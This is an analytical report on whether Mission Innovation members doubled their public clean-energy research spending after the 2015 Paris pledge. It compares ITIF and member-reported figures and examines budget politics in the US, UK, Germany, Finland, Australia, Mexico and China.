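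By ITIF's figures, the Netherlands doubled its spending, but a year late and for only one year. ITIF put Dutch spending at $563 million in 2021, 112 percent above its 2015 figure. Spending then dropped to $365 million in 2022. ITIF seems to have overlooked this result, since it wrote that Spain had reached the goal by 2021 and France by 2022, and that the other countries still had not.

Canada was the last of the six to reach its target. In March 2021, Mission Innovation listed only the other five as having doubled their spending, based on figures members had submitted in 2020. Canada had reported C$539 million in the third year, 39 percent above its baseline, and needed about C$773 million, so it must have raised its spending by more than two-fifths in the last two years. ITIF found a rise of 56 percent in real terms by 2020. If prices rose 2 percent a year, that is about 72 percent before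 adjusting for inflation, which accounts for some of the gap. Canada also counted its fast-growing research on oil and gas, which ITIF normally leaves out. These two differences may be enough to explain the disagreement, but Mission Innovation did not publish Canada's final amount with its list, so this can't be checked from the list alone.

Norway is harder to explain. Its baseline was the average of 2013 to 2015, or 1.132 billion kroner, which Mission Innovation converted to $140 million. ITIF put Norwegian spending in 2015 at $300 million. The two figures use different currency conversions, but Norway seems to have declared roughly half of its clean-energy research. If it had doubled that half with new money, its total would have risen by about 50 percent, but ITIF found no rise. Norway may have moved money from undeclared programmes into declared ones, or it may have cut the undeclared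 ones for unrelated reasons. ITIF's Norwegian figures may also be wrong. ITIF's *Mission Critical*, published in January 2022, listed Norway as the only country spending more than 0.1 percent of its national income on low-carbon energy research, but the 2023 count put Norway's share at 0.077 percent in 2015 and 0.073 percent in 2020.

The gap is widest for Chile, where the sums are smallest. Chile reported that its spending rose 89 percent by the third year, from 2.7 billion pesos (about $4 million) to 5.1 billion. ITIF's 2023 count shows Chilean spending falling by half, but its earlier report, *Mission Critical*, listed Chile among four countries that had doubled their spending, along with the United Kingdom and two countries outside Mission Innovation, New Zealand and Slovakia. *Mission Critical* used the latest year available for each country, and ITIF considered the 2020 data too incomplete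 to include in its chart of national spending. Chile may have doubled its spending by 2019 and then cut it by more than three-quarters in 2020, or the data may have been revised. A swing this large is plausible in such a small budget. Chile reported spending 1.2 billion pesos on biofuel research in its baseline and none the year after, and its spending on hydrogen research rose from nothing to 1.2 billion pesos between the second year and the third.

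The United Kingdom doubled its spending by every final count, though the counts differ on the size of the increase. The British government reported a rise from £200 million to £510 million by the third year, or 155 percent. ITIF found a rise of 78 percent over roughly the same period, and 113 percent by 2020.

Mexico, a founding member, probably doubled its spending but is on neither list. It reported going from 361 million pesos to 946 million in two years, a 162 percent increase, while ITIF's 2019 study put the rise at 341 percent, by far the largest of any member. Tufts University researchers Zdenka Myslikova and Amy Myers Jaffe also counted Mexico among the countries that had doubled by 2018, in an October 2020 opinion article. Mexico was no longer a member by the time of the final counts, and it is unclear whether its spending stayed at that level.

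### Members that nobody says doubled

The same disagreement applies to many of the other members. The first column of figures below compares each member's baseline with the latest figure it had reported by May 2019. That figure was for the member's third year, except for Australia, where it was for the second year, and France, where it was for the second year after its baseline.

| Member | Change in its own figures | ITIF, 2015 to 2020 |
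|---|---|---|
| Finland | +69% | −41% |
| Denmark | +66% | −12% |
| South Korea | +61% | +12% |
| Germany | +47% | +26% |
| Australia | +36% | −23% |
| European Union | +15% | +40% |
| France | +7% | +10% |
| Italy | −5% | +2% |

The periods differ by a year or two, so small gaps mean little. But Finland, Denmark and Australia all reported strong growth in the programmes they had chosen to count, while ITIF found that their total spending on clean-energy research had fallen. Finland declared a baseline of €55 million (about $65 million), while ITIF put the country's total for 2015 at $321 million. Most Finnish energy research was therefore outside the pledge, and the government could cut that research heavily without affecting its progress towards doubling.

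In the bottom three rows, the European Union, France and Italy all reported less growth than ITIF later found, which is evidence that governments did not always exaggerate. The EU and Italian figures were incomplete, and all three sets of figures stop before 2020. Still, none of the three waited or estimated generously to make itself look better.

### The 16 percent headline

In summarizing its 2023 count, ITIF wrote that members had increased their spending by only 16 percent. Its press release, *Most Nations Woefully Underinvest in Clean Energy Innovation Despite Pledges* (2023), mistakenly called this a 16 percent increase in "collective spending". ITIF's totals rise from $21,083 million to $26,798 million, an increase of 27 percent.

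The 16 percent is a simple average of the percentage changes of the 20 members in the table, so every member has the same weight. Chile's $7 million cut, which was 52 percent of its budget, lowers the average by more than the American increase of $2.4 billion raises it. Without Chile the average would be 20 percent, so $7 million out of $21 billion changes the headline figure by almost four percentage points.

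Each government promised to double its own spending, so an unweighted average is one reasonable way to measure how the typical member did. The median, which extreme cases affect less, is about 12 percent. But the unweighted average doesn't show how much more money went into clean-energy research overall.

ITIF's table also includes Belgium and Spain, neither of which fits the group that made the 2015 pledge. Belgium isn't on ITIF's own list of members, and it is the reason the table has 20 rows when ITIF wrote that it had data for 19 members. Its 66 percent rise lifts the average. Spain joined only in the second phase and never made the 2015 pledge. Removing both countries gives an average rise of 15 percent and leaves the rise in total spending at 27 percent. It also leaves five countries whose spending fell, compared with the six ITIF counted. One of the five is Norway, where spending fell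 by 1 percent.

The largest uncertainty in the 27 percent increase comes from the US data, which account for 43 percent of it. According to ITIF, the US government stopped reporting to the IEA after 2015, so ITIF used figures from the US Energy Information Administration. Some of the US growth may therefore come from combining two sources. Without the United States, the total for the other 19 countries rises by 23 percent. Italy's data add a smaller uncertainty, because ITIF used the country's 2019 figure for 2020 when nothing later was available.

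### How close the group came to doubling

To double in five years at a steady rate, spending has to grow 14.9 percent a year (1.149⁵ ≈ 2). ITIF's figure of 27 percent growth over five years works out to 4.9 percent a year. At that rate, doubling would take more than 14 years.

Mission Innovation's own figures were much closer to the required path, at least until the fourth year. The percentages below cover only the members that reported, which excludes the United States.

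| Year of the pledge | Rise needed at 14.9% a year | Rise that Mission Innovation reported |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 12.7% |
| Second | 32% | 38.8% |
| Third | 52% | 55% |
| Fourth | 74% | 60% |
| Fifth | 100% | About 72%, if the same members reported as in the fourth year |

The 72 percent figure is an estimate, because Mission Innovation reported the $5.8 billion increase without a baseline. The estimate uses the $8.1 billion baseline of the 18 members that had reported the year before. Adding the United States, with its baseline of $6.4 billion and ITIF's growth rate of 36 percent, lowers the result to about 56 percent.

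The group fell off the path in the fourth year, when growth almost stopped. According to the Climate Initiatives Platform, an online register of international climate schemes, reporting members were spending $4.8 billion more than their baselines in the third year and $4.9 billion more in the fourth. (Mission Innovation had originally given the third-year figure as $4.6 billion. Late reports or new exchange rates could explain the revision.)

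China accounted for much of both the rise and the stall. It reported 25 billion yuan for 2015, 25.5 billion for the first year, 35 billion for the second and 42 billion for 2018, a rise of 68 percent in three years. This was more than half of the group's increase at that point. It also put China ahead of schedule, with two years left to add the last 8 billion yuan of the 50 billion that Mission Innovation lists as its 2020 target. But in the fourth year China's increase over its baseline shrank from $2.6 billion to about $2 billion, and its share of the group's increase fell to almost 40 percent. The European Commission, Japan and the United Kingdom came next, with 9 percent each. China's spending may have fallen, or the 2018 figure, which looks like a projection, may have been too high. Either way, China isn't among the six countries that Mission Innovation named.

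China's spending on coal research grew by 84 percent between 2015 and 2018, compared with 59 percent for everything else. In its 2019 study, ITIF classed $1.4 billion of China's extra $2.6 billion as low-carbon research, including carbon capture, and $1.2 billion as fossil-fuel research.

China also claimed a top rank that it held only if one leaves out the United States, which had stopped sending in figures. On its fifth-anniversary page, Mission Innovation published China's claim that its government's $6.3 billion in 2018 ranked "first among member states for three consecutive years". Even the American baseline was $6.4 billion, and China had reported only about $3.9 billion in the first of those three years.

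ITIF's total omits China, so it could be too low for the group as a whole. Adding China's figures for the baseline and the fourth year, including coal, raises ITIF's estimate from 27 percent to roughly 31 percent. Estimates of the increase therefore range from 27 to 72 percent, depending mainly on whether one counts declared programmes or all clean-energy research. Counting all clean-energy research seems the better measure of what the public got, because moving money between programmes can't raise the total. In *Mission Critical*, ITIF calculated that members would have spent over $50 billion more by 2020 if every member had doubled its spending.

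### What people expected along the way

From 2018, outsiders expected spending to fall short of the pledge, though they disagreed about by how much. In December 2018, ITIF's *Omission Innovation* found that spending had risen since 2016 by 22 percent on members' own figures and by 9 percent on IEA data, which then ended in 2017. It forecast a rise of about 50 percent in five years, which Axios reported to a wider audience in *Energy research and development pledges are falling short*.

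ITIF based the forecast on very little evidence. It took a single year of 9 percent growth, assumed that countries outside the IEA were growing equally fast, and compounded that rate for five years. The IEA data also included countries that had not joined Mission Innovation, and had no 2017 estimates for Finland, France or South Korea. Members' spending had dipped slightly in 2016, the starting year, which also raised the growth rate. ITIF meant the forecast as a warning, but the growth it predicted was nearly twice what ITIF eventually found.

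By September 2019, ITIF had figures showing that members in the IEA database spent just over $20 billion in 2015, $19.7 billion in 2016 and $22.7 billion in 2018. ITIF compared the $2.6 billion increase since 2015 with the $9 billion it said members should have added by 2018, which is three of the five equal annual steps from $15 billion to $30 billion. This target was slightly generous to the governments because it used their declared baselines, which totaled $15 billion. Doubling the $20 billion that ITIF measured would have required an increase of $12 billion by 2018.

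Myslikova and Jaffe were more favourable a year later. They calculated that members' combined spending grew by roughly 40 percent between 2015 and 2018, close to the 37 percent in Mission Innovation's third-year figures once the United States is added back. They expected many members to miss their targets but wrote that the group "did what it said on the tin", because members had invested nearly $55 billion by 2018 and the cost of many clean technologies had fallen dramatically. They also noted that gains could disappear quickly, as when India raised its spending by 44 percent in 2018 and cut it by almost 30 percent in 2019, returning it to about its earlier level.

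### How the choice of yardstick changes the result

Members reported their spending without adjusting for inflation. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, doubling a budget in five years is a real rise of 81 percent (2 ÷ 1.02⁵ = 1.81). With 5 percent inflation it is only 57 percent, so the pledge required a smaller real increase from countries where prices were rising quickly. ITIF used constant prices, so with 2 percent inflation a government could have doubled its budget before adjustment and appeared in ITIF's table with a rise of only about 81 percent. No country in the table falls between 81 and 100 percent, so counting unadjusted doublings at that inflation rate would not add any country to the one ITIF lists as having doubled its spending.

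The choice of exchange rate affects the group's percentage increase in spending but hardly affects any single country's. Converting a country's first and last figures at the same rate leaves its percentage change the same, but the rate determines how much the country adds to the group's total. Italy's baseline of €222 million was about $260 million at the market rate that Mission Innovation's secretariat used and $330 million at the purchasing power rate in ITIF's 2019 study, so the same Italian programme adds about a quarter more to ITIF's total.

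The choice of end year can reverse a country's result. Spain spent $149 million in 2020 and $1,157 million in 2021, nearly eight times as much. France had raised its spending by only 10 percent by 2020 but had more than doubled it by 2022, to $4.8 billion. Belgium's spending was 66 percent above its 2015 level in 2020 but slightly below it in 2021. Research budgets vary sharply from year to year, especially when they include demonstration plants, so comparing two single years will pick up some of this noise. An average of the last two or three years would be more reliable. It would probably make the Dutch result look weaker but leave the United Kingdom's intact, since British spending stayed above $1.5 billion in both 2021 and 2022.

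ITIF argued that the best test is spending as a share of national income, because a growing economy makes it easier to spend more. It put the increase by this measure at 14 percent, which is again close to an average of each country's percentage change. The average share rose by only 8 percent, from 0.0469 percent of national income to 0.0507 percent. The pandemic had also shrunk many economies in 2020, which raised spending as a share of national income. ITIF's figures imply that the British economy was about 4 percent smaller in 2020 than in 2015, which is why British spending rose by 113 percent in money but by 121 percent as a share of national income.

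Measuring spending as a share of national income also changes which countries look generous. The United Kingdom more than doubled its share, from 0.022 percent, one of the lowest in the table, to 0.049 percent, but ranked 13th out of 20. France ranked first with 0.094 percent, after an increase of only a tenth. Finland cut its spending by two-fifths and still ranked third, with 0.076 percent.

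## Why most governments fell short

Research money usually passes through five stages before it reaches scientists. A national leader promises it, the energy ministry requests it, the finance ministry trims the request to fit the rest of the budget, the legislature appropriates a sum, and an agency awards it to laboratories and companies.

The doubling pledge failed at different stages in different countries. In the United States, Congress refused most of the first increase, and then a new president asked for cuts. Germany's government planned an increase that was too small to meet the pledge. The United Kingdom succeeded partly because its finance ministry had approved some of the money before the leaders met in Paris. Spending fell in Finland and Australia, but the international figures don't show who decided to cut it.

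### Britain had set aside money before Paris

George Osborne, the British finance minister, published a spending review on 25 November 2015, five days before Mission Innovation launched. The review set departments' budgets for several years. The UK government's *Department of Energy and Climate Change's settlement at the Spending Review 2015* (2015) included "doubling DECC's innovation programme to £500 million over 5 years". A minister's written answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, gave the figure as £505 million.

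Osborne was cutting most other spending. The energy department had to find savings of 22 percent in its running costs by 2019–20, and its total budget was due to fall from £3.3 billion to £3.2 billion. He could spare research from the cuts because it cost so little. If the innovation programme had cost about £50 million a year before it was doubled, the increase took up only about 1.5 percent of the department's budget.

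Officials probably had the coming pledge in mind. The UK government's *Spending Review and Autumn Statement 2015* (2015) followed the doubling with a promise to work with other countries on "collaboration and transparency in clean energy research", and Gates and Moniz had been planning the Paris announcement since August. The British baseline was the average for 2013 to 2015, so the increase Osborne announced on 25 November counted in full towards the pledge David Cameron's government made on 30 November.

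But the spending review committed to doubling only the innovation programme. Mission Innovation's *United Kingdom* gives the national target as more than £400 million in 2020–21, up from £200 million. The programme would average about £100 million a year, roughly half of it new money, so it would supply about a quarter of the extra £200 million Britain needed.

The rest came from several other budgets. The energy department's settlement also included at least £250 million over five years for nuclear research, according to World Nuclear News' *UK sets aside funds for 'ambitious' nuclear research and development program*. Some of this may overlap with the innovation programme, which was also meant to support small reactors. The national research funding body and the transport and foreign ministries contributed too. Up to £100 million of the spending in 2020 was for projects to help developing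 countries, and some of that may have come from the aid budget, which the law fixed at 0.7 percent of national income. Mission Innovation reported that the government expected to have invested more than £3 billion in low-carbon energy innovation between 2015 and 2021, compared with the £2.5 billion it had planned in 2017. The programme in Osborne's announcement was about a sixth of the £3 billion.

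The plan also survived a change of government. Cameron resigned in 2016, and his successor, Theresa May, abolished the energy department. The business department took over the £505 million programme and kept it at its full size. Parliament rarely changes a British government's spending plans, so once the Treasury had agreed to the money, a later vote was unlikely to take it away. By 2019–20 the government was reporting £533 million a year to Mission Innovation, well above its target.

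### Congress refused the first American increase

The plan to double American spending by fiscal year 2021 appears in the White House's *Advancing Clean Energy Research and Development in the President's FY 2017 Budget* (2016) and in the US government's official budget volume, *Analytical Perspectives*. Barack Obama left office in January 2017, so he could propose only the first of the plan's five budgets.

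President Obama requested $7.7 billion for clean-energy research across 12 agencies for 2017. This was an increase of 20 percent, while a steady doubling required 15 percent a year. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2017 Budget Overview* called the request "a first step in support of Mission Innovation". About three-quarters of the money was for the Department of Energy. The largest increase was for the department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington, described as the main means of carrying out the American pledge.

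Obama also tried to protect some of the money from yearly votes. Congress has to approve most research funding, known as discretionary spending, every year, while mandatory spending continues under a standing law until Congress changes it. Obama proposed $1.85 billion of mandatory spending over five years for the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky new ideas. This was the part of his plan most like Britain's multi-year settlement. Combined with ARPA-E's discretionary funding, it would have brought the agency's budget to about $1 billion by 2021.

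The table shows how the House and Senate responded to his discretionary request. The figures come from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and all changes are relative to 2016.

| Department of Energy office | 2016 budget | Obama's request | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency and renewables | $2,073m | +39.8% | −12.0% | 0.0% |
| ARPA-E | $291m | +20.3% | +5.1% | +0.6% |
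| Nuclear energy | $986m | +0.8% | +2.6% | +7.3% |
| Fossil energy | $869m | −26.5% | +6.3% | −1.8% |
| Science | $5,350m | +4.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% |

The House defeated its spending bill on the floor, and the government ran on a series of temporary funding measures. The final law gave the efficiency and renewables office only a slight increase and raised ARPA-E's budget by 5.2 percent, to $306 million, AIP reported. Congress approved none of the $2.26 billion in new mandatory money that Obama had proposed for the Department of Energy.

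Congress rejected the request because it preferred to spend the money on other things, not because it wanted to spend less overall. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, the final energy and water budget was $1.27 billion higher than Obama had requested. Congress rejected his proposed cuts to water projects and raised the budgets for nuclear and fossil energy. Some of the nuclear and fossil research counted towards the American pledge, but the increases were far too small to make up for the rejected request.

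### The next president asked for cuts and Congress passed increases

In May 2017, Donald Trump's administration asked Congress to cut the efficiency and renewables office's budget by nearly 70 percent, from about $2.1 billion to $636 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOE’s Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE)*. The administration also wanted to close ARPA-E. It argued that the government should fund "early-stage" research and leave more mature technologies to industry.

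House appropriators at first accepted some of the deep cuts the president had requested for 2018, voting to close ARPA-E and cut the renewables office by almost half, AIP reported. Senate appropriators strongly opposed closing the agency, and ARPA-E ended up with $353 million, 15 percent more than the year before and its highest yearly budget up to then, according to AIP. A Congress with Republican majorities in both chambers increased the department's total energy research funding by 14 percent for 2018 and another 5 percent for 2019, according to ITIF's *Senate Appropriations* (2019). The 2018 increase was almost as large as the doubling path required.

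Congress repeatedly rejected Trump's proposed cuts to energy research. *Final FY19 Appropriations* (Thomas 2018) reported that Trump signed the 2019 budget even though it rejected his cuts for the second year in a row. In his 2020 request, he tried to defund ARPA-E for a third time, according to AIP. His 2021 request proposed a fourth round of large cuts (ITIF 2020), including 76 percent from solar research and 78 percent from wind research, according to Zhang and colleagues. They also found that Congress kept funding at or above Obama-era levels in every area except fusion.

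Congress's increases for 2018 and 2019 add up to almost 20 percent. Staying on pace to double required 32 percent over two years, and Congress had already fallen behind by refusing most of Obama's request. By 2020 American spending was 36 percent higher than in 2015 by ITIF's count, a larger rise than in most member countries.

The American shortfall has two documented causes. In 2016 the president asked for enough money and Congress refused. From 2017 Congress was willing to pass increases, but it had to start from a presidential request for deep cuts. Congress might have come closer to doubling the funding if a president had pressed for it in 2018, though the budget documents can't confirm this.

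### Germany planned less than a doubling

Germany, like Britain, set its energy research budget several years ahead. According to Zhang and colleagues, the cabinet planned to spend €6.4 billion between 2018 and 2022, 45 percent more than in the previous five years. Assuming steady growth, that is an increase of about 8 percent a year, roughly half the rate needed to double the budget in five years.

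The two five-year periods don't match the pledge period exactly, and Germany did not count all of its energy research towards the pledge. But parliament and the funding agencies were probably not the main obstacle, because the plan shows that Germany's ministers had not asked for enough money to double the country's total energy research. A multi-year budget protects an increase from later cuts only if ministers include the increase in it.

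### Finland started high and Australia started low

A full doubling was probably unrealistic for Finland. In 2015 it already spent 0.137 percent of its national income on clean-energy research, the highest share in ITIF's table. Doubling its spending would have raised that share to about 0.27 percent, unless the economy grew quickly. That is almost three times the 0.094 percent that France, the leader in 2020, spent that year. ITIF recommends 0.1 percent as a goal for all members.

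But Finland had declared only about a fifth of its research, so it could have kept its promise by raising total spending by about a fifth. The high starting level also doesn't explain why spending fell by 41 percent, since a government that thought it already spent enough could have kept its budget unchanged.

ITIF's figures show that Finland's spending fell from $321 million in 2015 to $189 million in 2020, but they do not explain why. ITIF's *The Global Energy Innovation Index* (2019) had already listed Finland among the countries spending less than in 2015. Some of the fall may have come before Finland joined Mission Innovation in November 2016. The Finnish government meanwhile reported strong growth in the programmes it had declared. If that growth lasted until 2020, spending on the programmes it had not declared must have fallen by more than the total drop of $132 million.

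The cut may reflect a general reduction in Finland's public research, or a few large projects may have made spending unusually high in 2015. The end of one large efficiency programme could also have had a big effect, since energy efficiency received $125 million of Finland's $221 million energy research budget in 2018, according to Zhang and colleagues. These explanations are conjecture until someone traces the decisions through Finnish budgets.

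Australia cut its spending by 23 percent from a very low level. It spent 0.0135 percent of its national income on clean-energy research in 2015, about a tenth of Finland's share, and 0.0094 percent in 2020. Only Chile spent a smaller share in either year. Doubling would have cost about $180 million a year in an economy of more than a trillion dollars, so Australia could very likely have afforded it.

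Australia also had energy research money that it could have redirected. According to Zhang and colleagues, it spent $49 million on fossil fuel research in 2018, slightly more than on renewable energy research. About a third of the $49 million was for carbon capture. The remaining $33 million would have covered most of the $42 million fall in clean-energy research spending.

One possible explanation is that a few demonstration projects ended. The figures Australia sent to Mission Innovation, which rose by 36 percent, left out demonstration. The IEA data normally include it, so finished projects would lower ITIF's count without affecting Australia's own. This would fit both sets of figures, but it is also unproven. Australian spending later recovered, rising to $229 million in 2021 and $300 million in 2022, about 65 percent above its 2015 level.

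### Mexico's research money depended on oil

Mexico paid for much of its energy research through a fund linked to its oil industry. Until 2015 the fund received 0.65 percent of the value of the oil and gas the country extracted. The government then changed the formula to 0.65 percent of the oil revenue it expected for the coming year. Zhang and colleagues found that clean-energy research spending by the government and state-owned companies fell from $309 million in 2014 to $152 million in 2017, and they attribute the fall to the new formula.

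Mexico's reports to Mission Innovation and ITIF's data both showed a large increase over a similar period. Zhang and colleagues note the conflict but don't resolve it. Part of the difference may come from the state-owned companies and from the study's earlier starting year. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the Mexican pledge failed before any legislature could consider a larger research budget, because an existing rule set how much money the fund received and the pledge alone could not change that rule.

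Mexico's research spending had already fallen by half before Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office, according to Zhang and colleagues' figures. López Obrador, who won the presidency in 2018, wanted energy spending to concentrate on modernising oil refineries, and he cancelled an auction for clean energy projects. His policies may explain why Mexico gave up full membership, but not the earlier fall in research spending.

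Indonesia, which had promised to multiply its budget by nine, left the group. Patrick Child, who chaired Mission Innovation's steering committee, confirmed the departure in Science|Business' *As US and China make climate declaration, Mission Innovation sets fresh objectives* (2021), adding, "We don't want to have passengers." He did not give Indonesia's reasons. Indonesia had supplied only one year of spending figures by 2019, so outsiders could not tell how far it had got or what had gone wrong.

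The United States stopped reporting its spending but remained a member. By late 2023, ITIF also had no figures after 2020 for Brazil or Italy. A member that expected to miss its target could therefore report the shortfall, stay without reporting, or leave.

### Leaders could not commit their legislatures or successors

The American documents strongly support the view that leaders promised money they did not control. Obama got only a small part of the first increase he requested, and another president would propose the other four budgets.

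Britain's promise was more believable from the start because its parliament normally passes the government's budget and its finance minister had already agreed to some of the money.

Yet Congress's power over the budget, which blocked Obama's request, later protected American research from Trump's proposed cuts. ITIF credits the increases in funding to members of both parties in Congress who rejected his proposals. If presidents could set research budgets alone, spending might have risen faster in 2017 but would probably have collapsed in 2018. An independent legislature can therefore protect existing programmes, even though it makes a doubling harder to promise.

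This explanation works less well outside the United States. Governments in Finland and Australia normally get their budgets through parliament, but spending fell in both countries. China's legislature is unlikely to refuse its leaders money, yet China isn't on Mission Innovation's list of members that doubled their spending. Myslikova and Jaffe noted that its spending slowed in 2019. These governments more likely gave other spending a higher priority, although their reasons are documented in less detail than the American ones.

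### Nobody paid a price for missing the target

The pledge carried no penalty, so a finance minister looking for savings could cut clean-energy research with few consequences. Governments also had little reason to fear embarrassment, since they could cut their total spending and still report progress. ITIF complained that almost everyone had forgotten the research promise, though many organisations tracked countries' promises on emissions.

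ITIF considered this lack of accountability serious enough to recommend excluding members from Mission Innovation if they refuse to report accurate figures or to keep increasing their spending. Exclusion would be a mild punishment, but it would at least make membership meaningful.

No member faced penalties, so their absence can help explain why the group did badly on average, but not why Britain more than doubled its spending while Finland cut its own by two-fifths. There is also no version of Mission Innovation with penalties to compare it with. Stricter rules might have produced more money, but they might also have persuaded several governments not to join, or to declare even smaller baselines.

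The pledge is documented as having no penalties, but the effect of this on spending is an inference. The lack of penalties probably allowed other pressures to hold spending down. A minister still needed some reason to cut the budget or leave it alone, but had one less reason to raise it.

### The same goal suited some countries better than others

Governments that spent a smaller share of national income on clean-energy research in 2015 increased their spending faster on average, as we would expect if starting levels mattered. ITIF has figures for 18 governments that made the original pledge or joined during the first phase and remained members. Between 2015 and 2020, spending rose by an average of 26 percent among the nine that started with the smallest shares, and by 5 percent among the nine that started with the largest. The five largest increases were all in the first group: the United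 Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands, the European Union and the United States.

But Australia and Chile had the two lowest starting levels, and both cut their spending. A low starting level made doubling cheaper, but it didn't make a government want to do it. Some of the pattern may also be a statistical accident. Budgets that were unusually high in 2015 were likely to fall back towards their normal level, and unusually low ones were likely to rise, whatever governments thought of the pledge.

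Child told Science|Business that doubling was "quite a stretch" for a number of members. Unequal starting points are a good reason why total spending did not double in countries like Finland. They are a weaker excuse for governments that missed their targets, because each government chose the programmes from which its target was calculated.

### Cheap oil and cheaper renewables

Public spending on energy research used to follow the price of oil. Governments looked for alternatives when oil was expensive and lost interest when it became cheap. Oil prices fell sharply in 2014 and stayed well below their earlier peak throughout the pledge period, so if that pattern still held, Mission Innovation began at a bad time.

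Zhang and colleagues think the old pattern is ending, because government energy research regained momentum between 2016 and 2018, when oil was still fairly cheap. They also argue that low prices encouraged oil exporters, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Brazil, to put more money into clean energy, presumably to depend less on oil. But their own figures for Mexico show a fall.

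Mexico is the only country here with a documented link between oil income and research budgets. Low oil prices could have weakened support elsewhere, but the United States and Britain both increased research spending while prices were low. Oil may have had some effect on the average, but clearly not enough to stop a government that wanted to spend more.

The falling cost of solar and wind power could have had a similar effect. A minister who sees private companies building solar farms without much help may decide that the government has done its job. In October 2020 Myslikova and Jaffe warned that governments "sensing clean energy costs are falling" might cut their research budgets. This was a prediction about the years after the pledge period, not evidence of what happened during it.

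The Trump administration's argument for leaving later-stage work to industry is the closest thing to a documented example of falling costs leading a government to seek cuts. But falling costs can't have been its only motive, because it also wanted to close ARPA-E, which funds the kind of new and risky ideas companies avoid. Congress rejected the argument every year.

Government spending on renewable energy research stopped growing at about $5 billion a year worldwide, but Zhang and colleagues date this to 2012, three years before the pledge. As solar and wind supplied more of Germany's electricity, the government moved research money towards storage and fitting unpredictable power sources into the grid, while the total kept rising. Cheaper solar panels can therefore create new research problems as well as solve old ones, and their net effect on research budgets is unclear.

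### Could governments have spent the money well?

A research budget can grow faster than the supply of good projects. Universities need time to train scientists, and agencies need staff to choose between proposals. If a government doubles the budget too quickly, it may pay more for the same work or fund projects it would once have rejected. A finance ministry could reasonably prefer a slower increase.

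Zhang and colleagues raise this concern but say there is no evidence for it yet. The two studies they cite date from 2015 and 2016, too early to cover what happened under the pledge.

Governments can raise research budgets very quickly when they decide to. The 2009 stimulus programmes increased public spending on energy research worldwide by almost a third in a single year. By ITIF's count, France, Spain and Australia more than doubled their clean-energy research budgets within two years of 2020.

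Sustaining higher spending seems to be harder. After 2009 only a handful of countries, including Germany, Britain and China, did so. Most of these figures are budgets, so they don't show whether laboratories used the money well or received it on time. Limited capacity may have been a good reason for caution in small research systems such as Chile's, but none of the British, American or German budget documents gives it as the reason for a smaller increase.

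### The pandemic came too late

Covid-19 gave governments an obvious reason to miss a target due in 2020 or 2021. Myslikova and Jaffe worried that the economic collapse would shrink research budgets. The pandemic also made work harder at ministries and laboratories, which could have delayed projects even where money was available.

But most of the shortfall existed before the pandemic. ITIF found in August 2019 that nine member countries and the European Union were spending less than in 2015. Mission Innovation's own figures showed that growth almost stopped in the pledge's fourth year, which for most members ended before the pandemic or shortly after it began.

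Some budgets recovered around the time the pandemic arrived. ITIF had listed ten members as spending less in 2019 than in 2015, and six of them were above their 2015 level in its final count for 2020. Italy's figure in that count was from 2019, however, and revisions to the data may explain some of the change. Between 2020 and 2021, spending rose in 12 of the 18 places for which ITIF had figures. Finland, Denmark and Chile had been cutting their spending before the pandemic and continued to do so.

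## Whether the pledge itself raised spending

The number of countries that doubled their budgets shows how many governments kept their promise, but not whether the promise changed what they spent. The additional spending caused by the pledge is the difference between what each government spent and what it would have spent if no country had signed it in Paris.

Suppose three countries each spend $100 million a year before the pledge. Five years later, the first spends $150 million and has missed its target, but if it would otherwise have spent $110 million, the pledge added $40 million a year. The second meets its target by reaching $200 million. If its finance ministry had already planned to spend that much, the pledge added nothing. The third has cut its budget to $80 million, but if it would have cut to $60 million without the pledge, the pledge still added $20 million a year.

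Researchers can only estimate what members would have spent without Mission Innovation. A common method takes the growth in members' spending after 2015 and subtracts the growth in non-members' spending over the same years. This assumes that spending in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

This method needs a good number of comparable non-members, but the founders alone held about 80 percent of the world's clean-energy research budgets. ITIF's 2023 table includes two countries that were outside the group during the first phase, Belgium and Spain, and their budgets were too erratic to show what the 18 members in the table would have done without the pledge. Between 2015 and 2020, the two countries' combined spending rose by 30 percent, while the members' spending rose by 27 percent, which would suggest that the pledge reduced growth by three percentage points. Over the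 next year, Belgium cut its budget by 40 percent and Spain increased its budget nearly eightfold, bringing their combined spending to more than three times its 2015 level.

### A study of eight major economies

The main attempt to separate the pledge's effect on spending from other influences is *Energy innovation funding and institutions in major economies*, which Jonas Meckling of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues published in Nature Energy in September 2022. They studied China, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2000 to 2018.

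The researchers built two datasets. One recorded public funding for energy research, development and demonstration in China, India and the IEA's member countries. It covered whole energy research budgets, not just the programmes governments had declared to Mission Innovation. The other listed 57 public institutions working on energy innovation in the eight economies, such as ARPA-E in the United States and the Carbon Trust in Britain.

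Excluding India, total energy research funding in these economies rose 84 percent, from $10.9 billion in 2001 to $20.1 billion in 2018, according to UC Berkeley's *New Study Examines Drivers of Government Investment in Energy Innovation*. The University of Cambridge reported that the share for "new clean" technologies, which include renewables, hydrogen, storage and efficiency but not nuclear power, rose from 46 to 63 percent. Funding for them must therefore have grown about 2.5-fold, from roughly $5.0 billion to $12.7 billion. (In Cipher News' *Global ‘coopetition’ accelerates public investment in energy innovation* (2022), one of the study's authors gave 84 percent as the growth in new clean energy alone, which seems to be a slip.) Nuclear funding hardly changed, at about $4.6 billion in 2001 and $4.8 billion in 2018, although its share fell from 42 to 24 percent and both universities described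 the growth in new clean energy as coming at its expense.

The pledge existed for only the last three of those years, so most of the growth had other causes. Clean-energy funding kept growing after oil prices fell, so Meckling and colleagues examined three other possible causes: the 2008 financial crisis, cooperation through Mission Innovation, and competition from China.

They found that stimulus spending after the crisis did not raise funding for new clean energy research by a statistically significant amount. The extra research money typically went to fossil fuels and nuclear power. The American stimulus of 2009 put $90 billion into clean energy, but presumably most of that paid for building things rather than research.

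The effect of Chinese competition built up over time. China increased its clean-energy research spending by at least 10 percent in every year but one between 2003 and 2014, the University of Cambridge reported, and other governments increasingly cited the competitive threat to justify their own budgets. They also involved companies more often. Partnerships between government and business made up 39 percent of the public institutions before 2014 and 63 percent of those that governments set up or reorganised from 2015 onwards.

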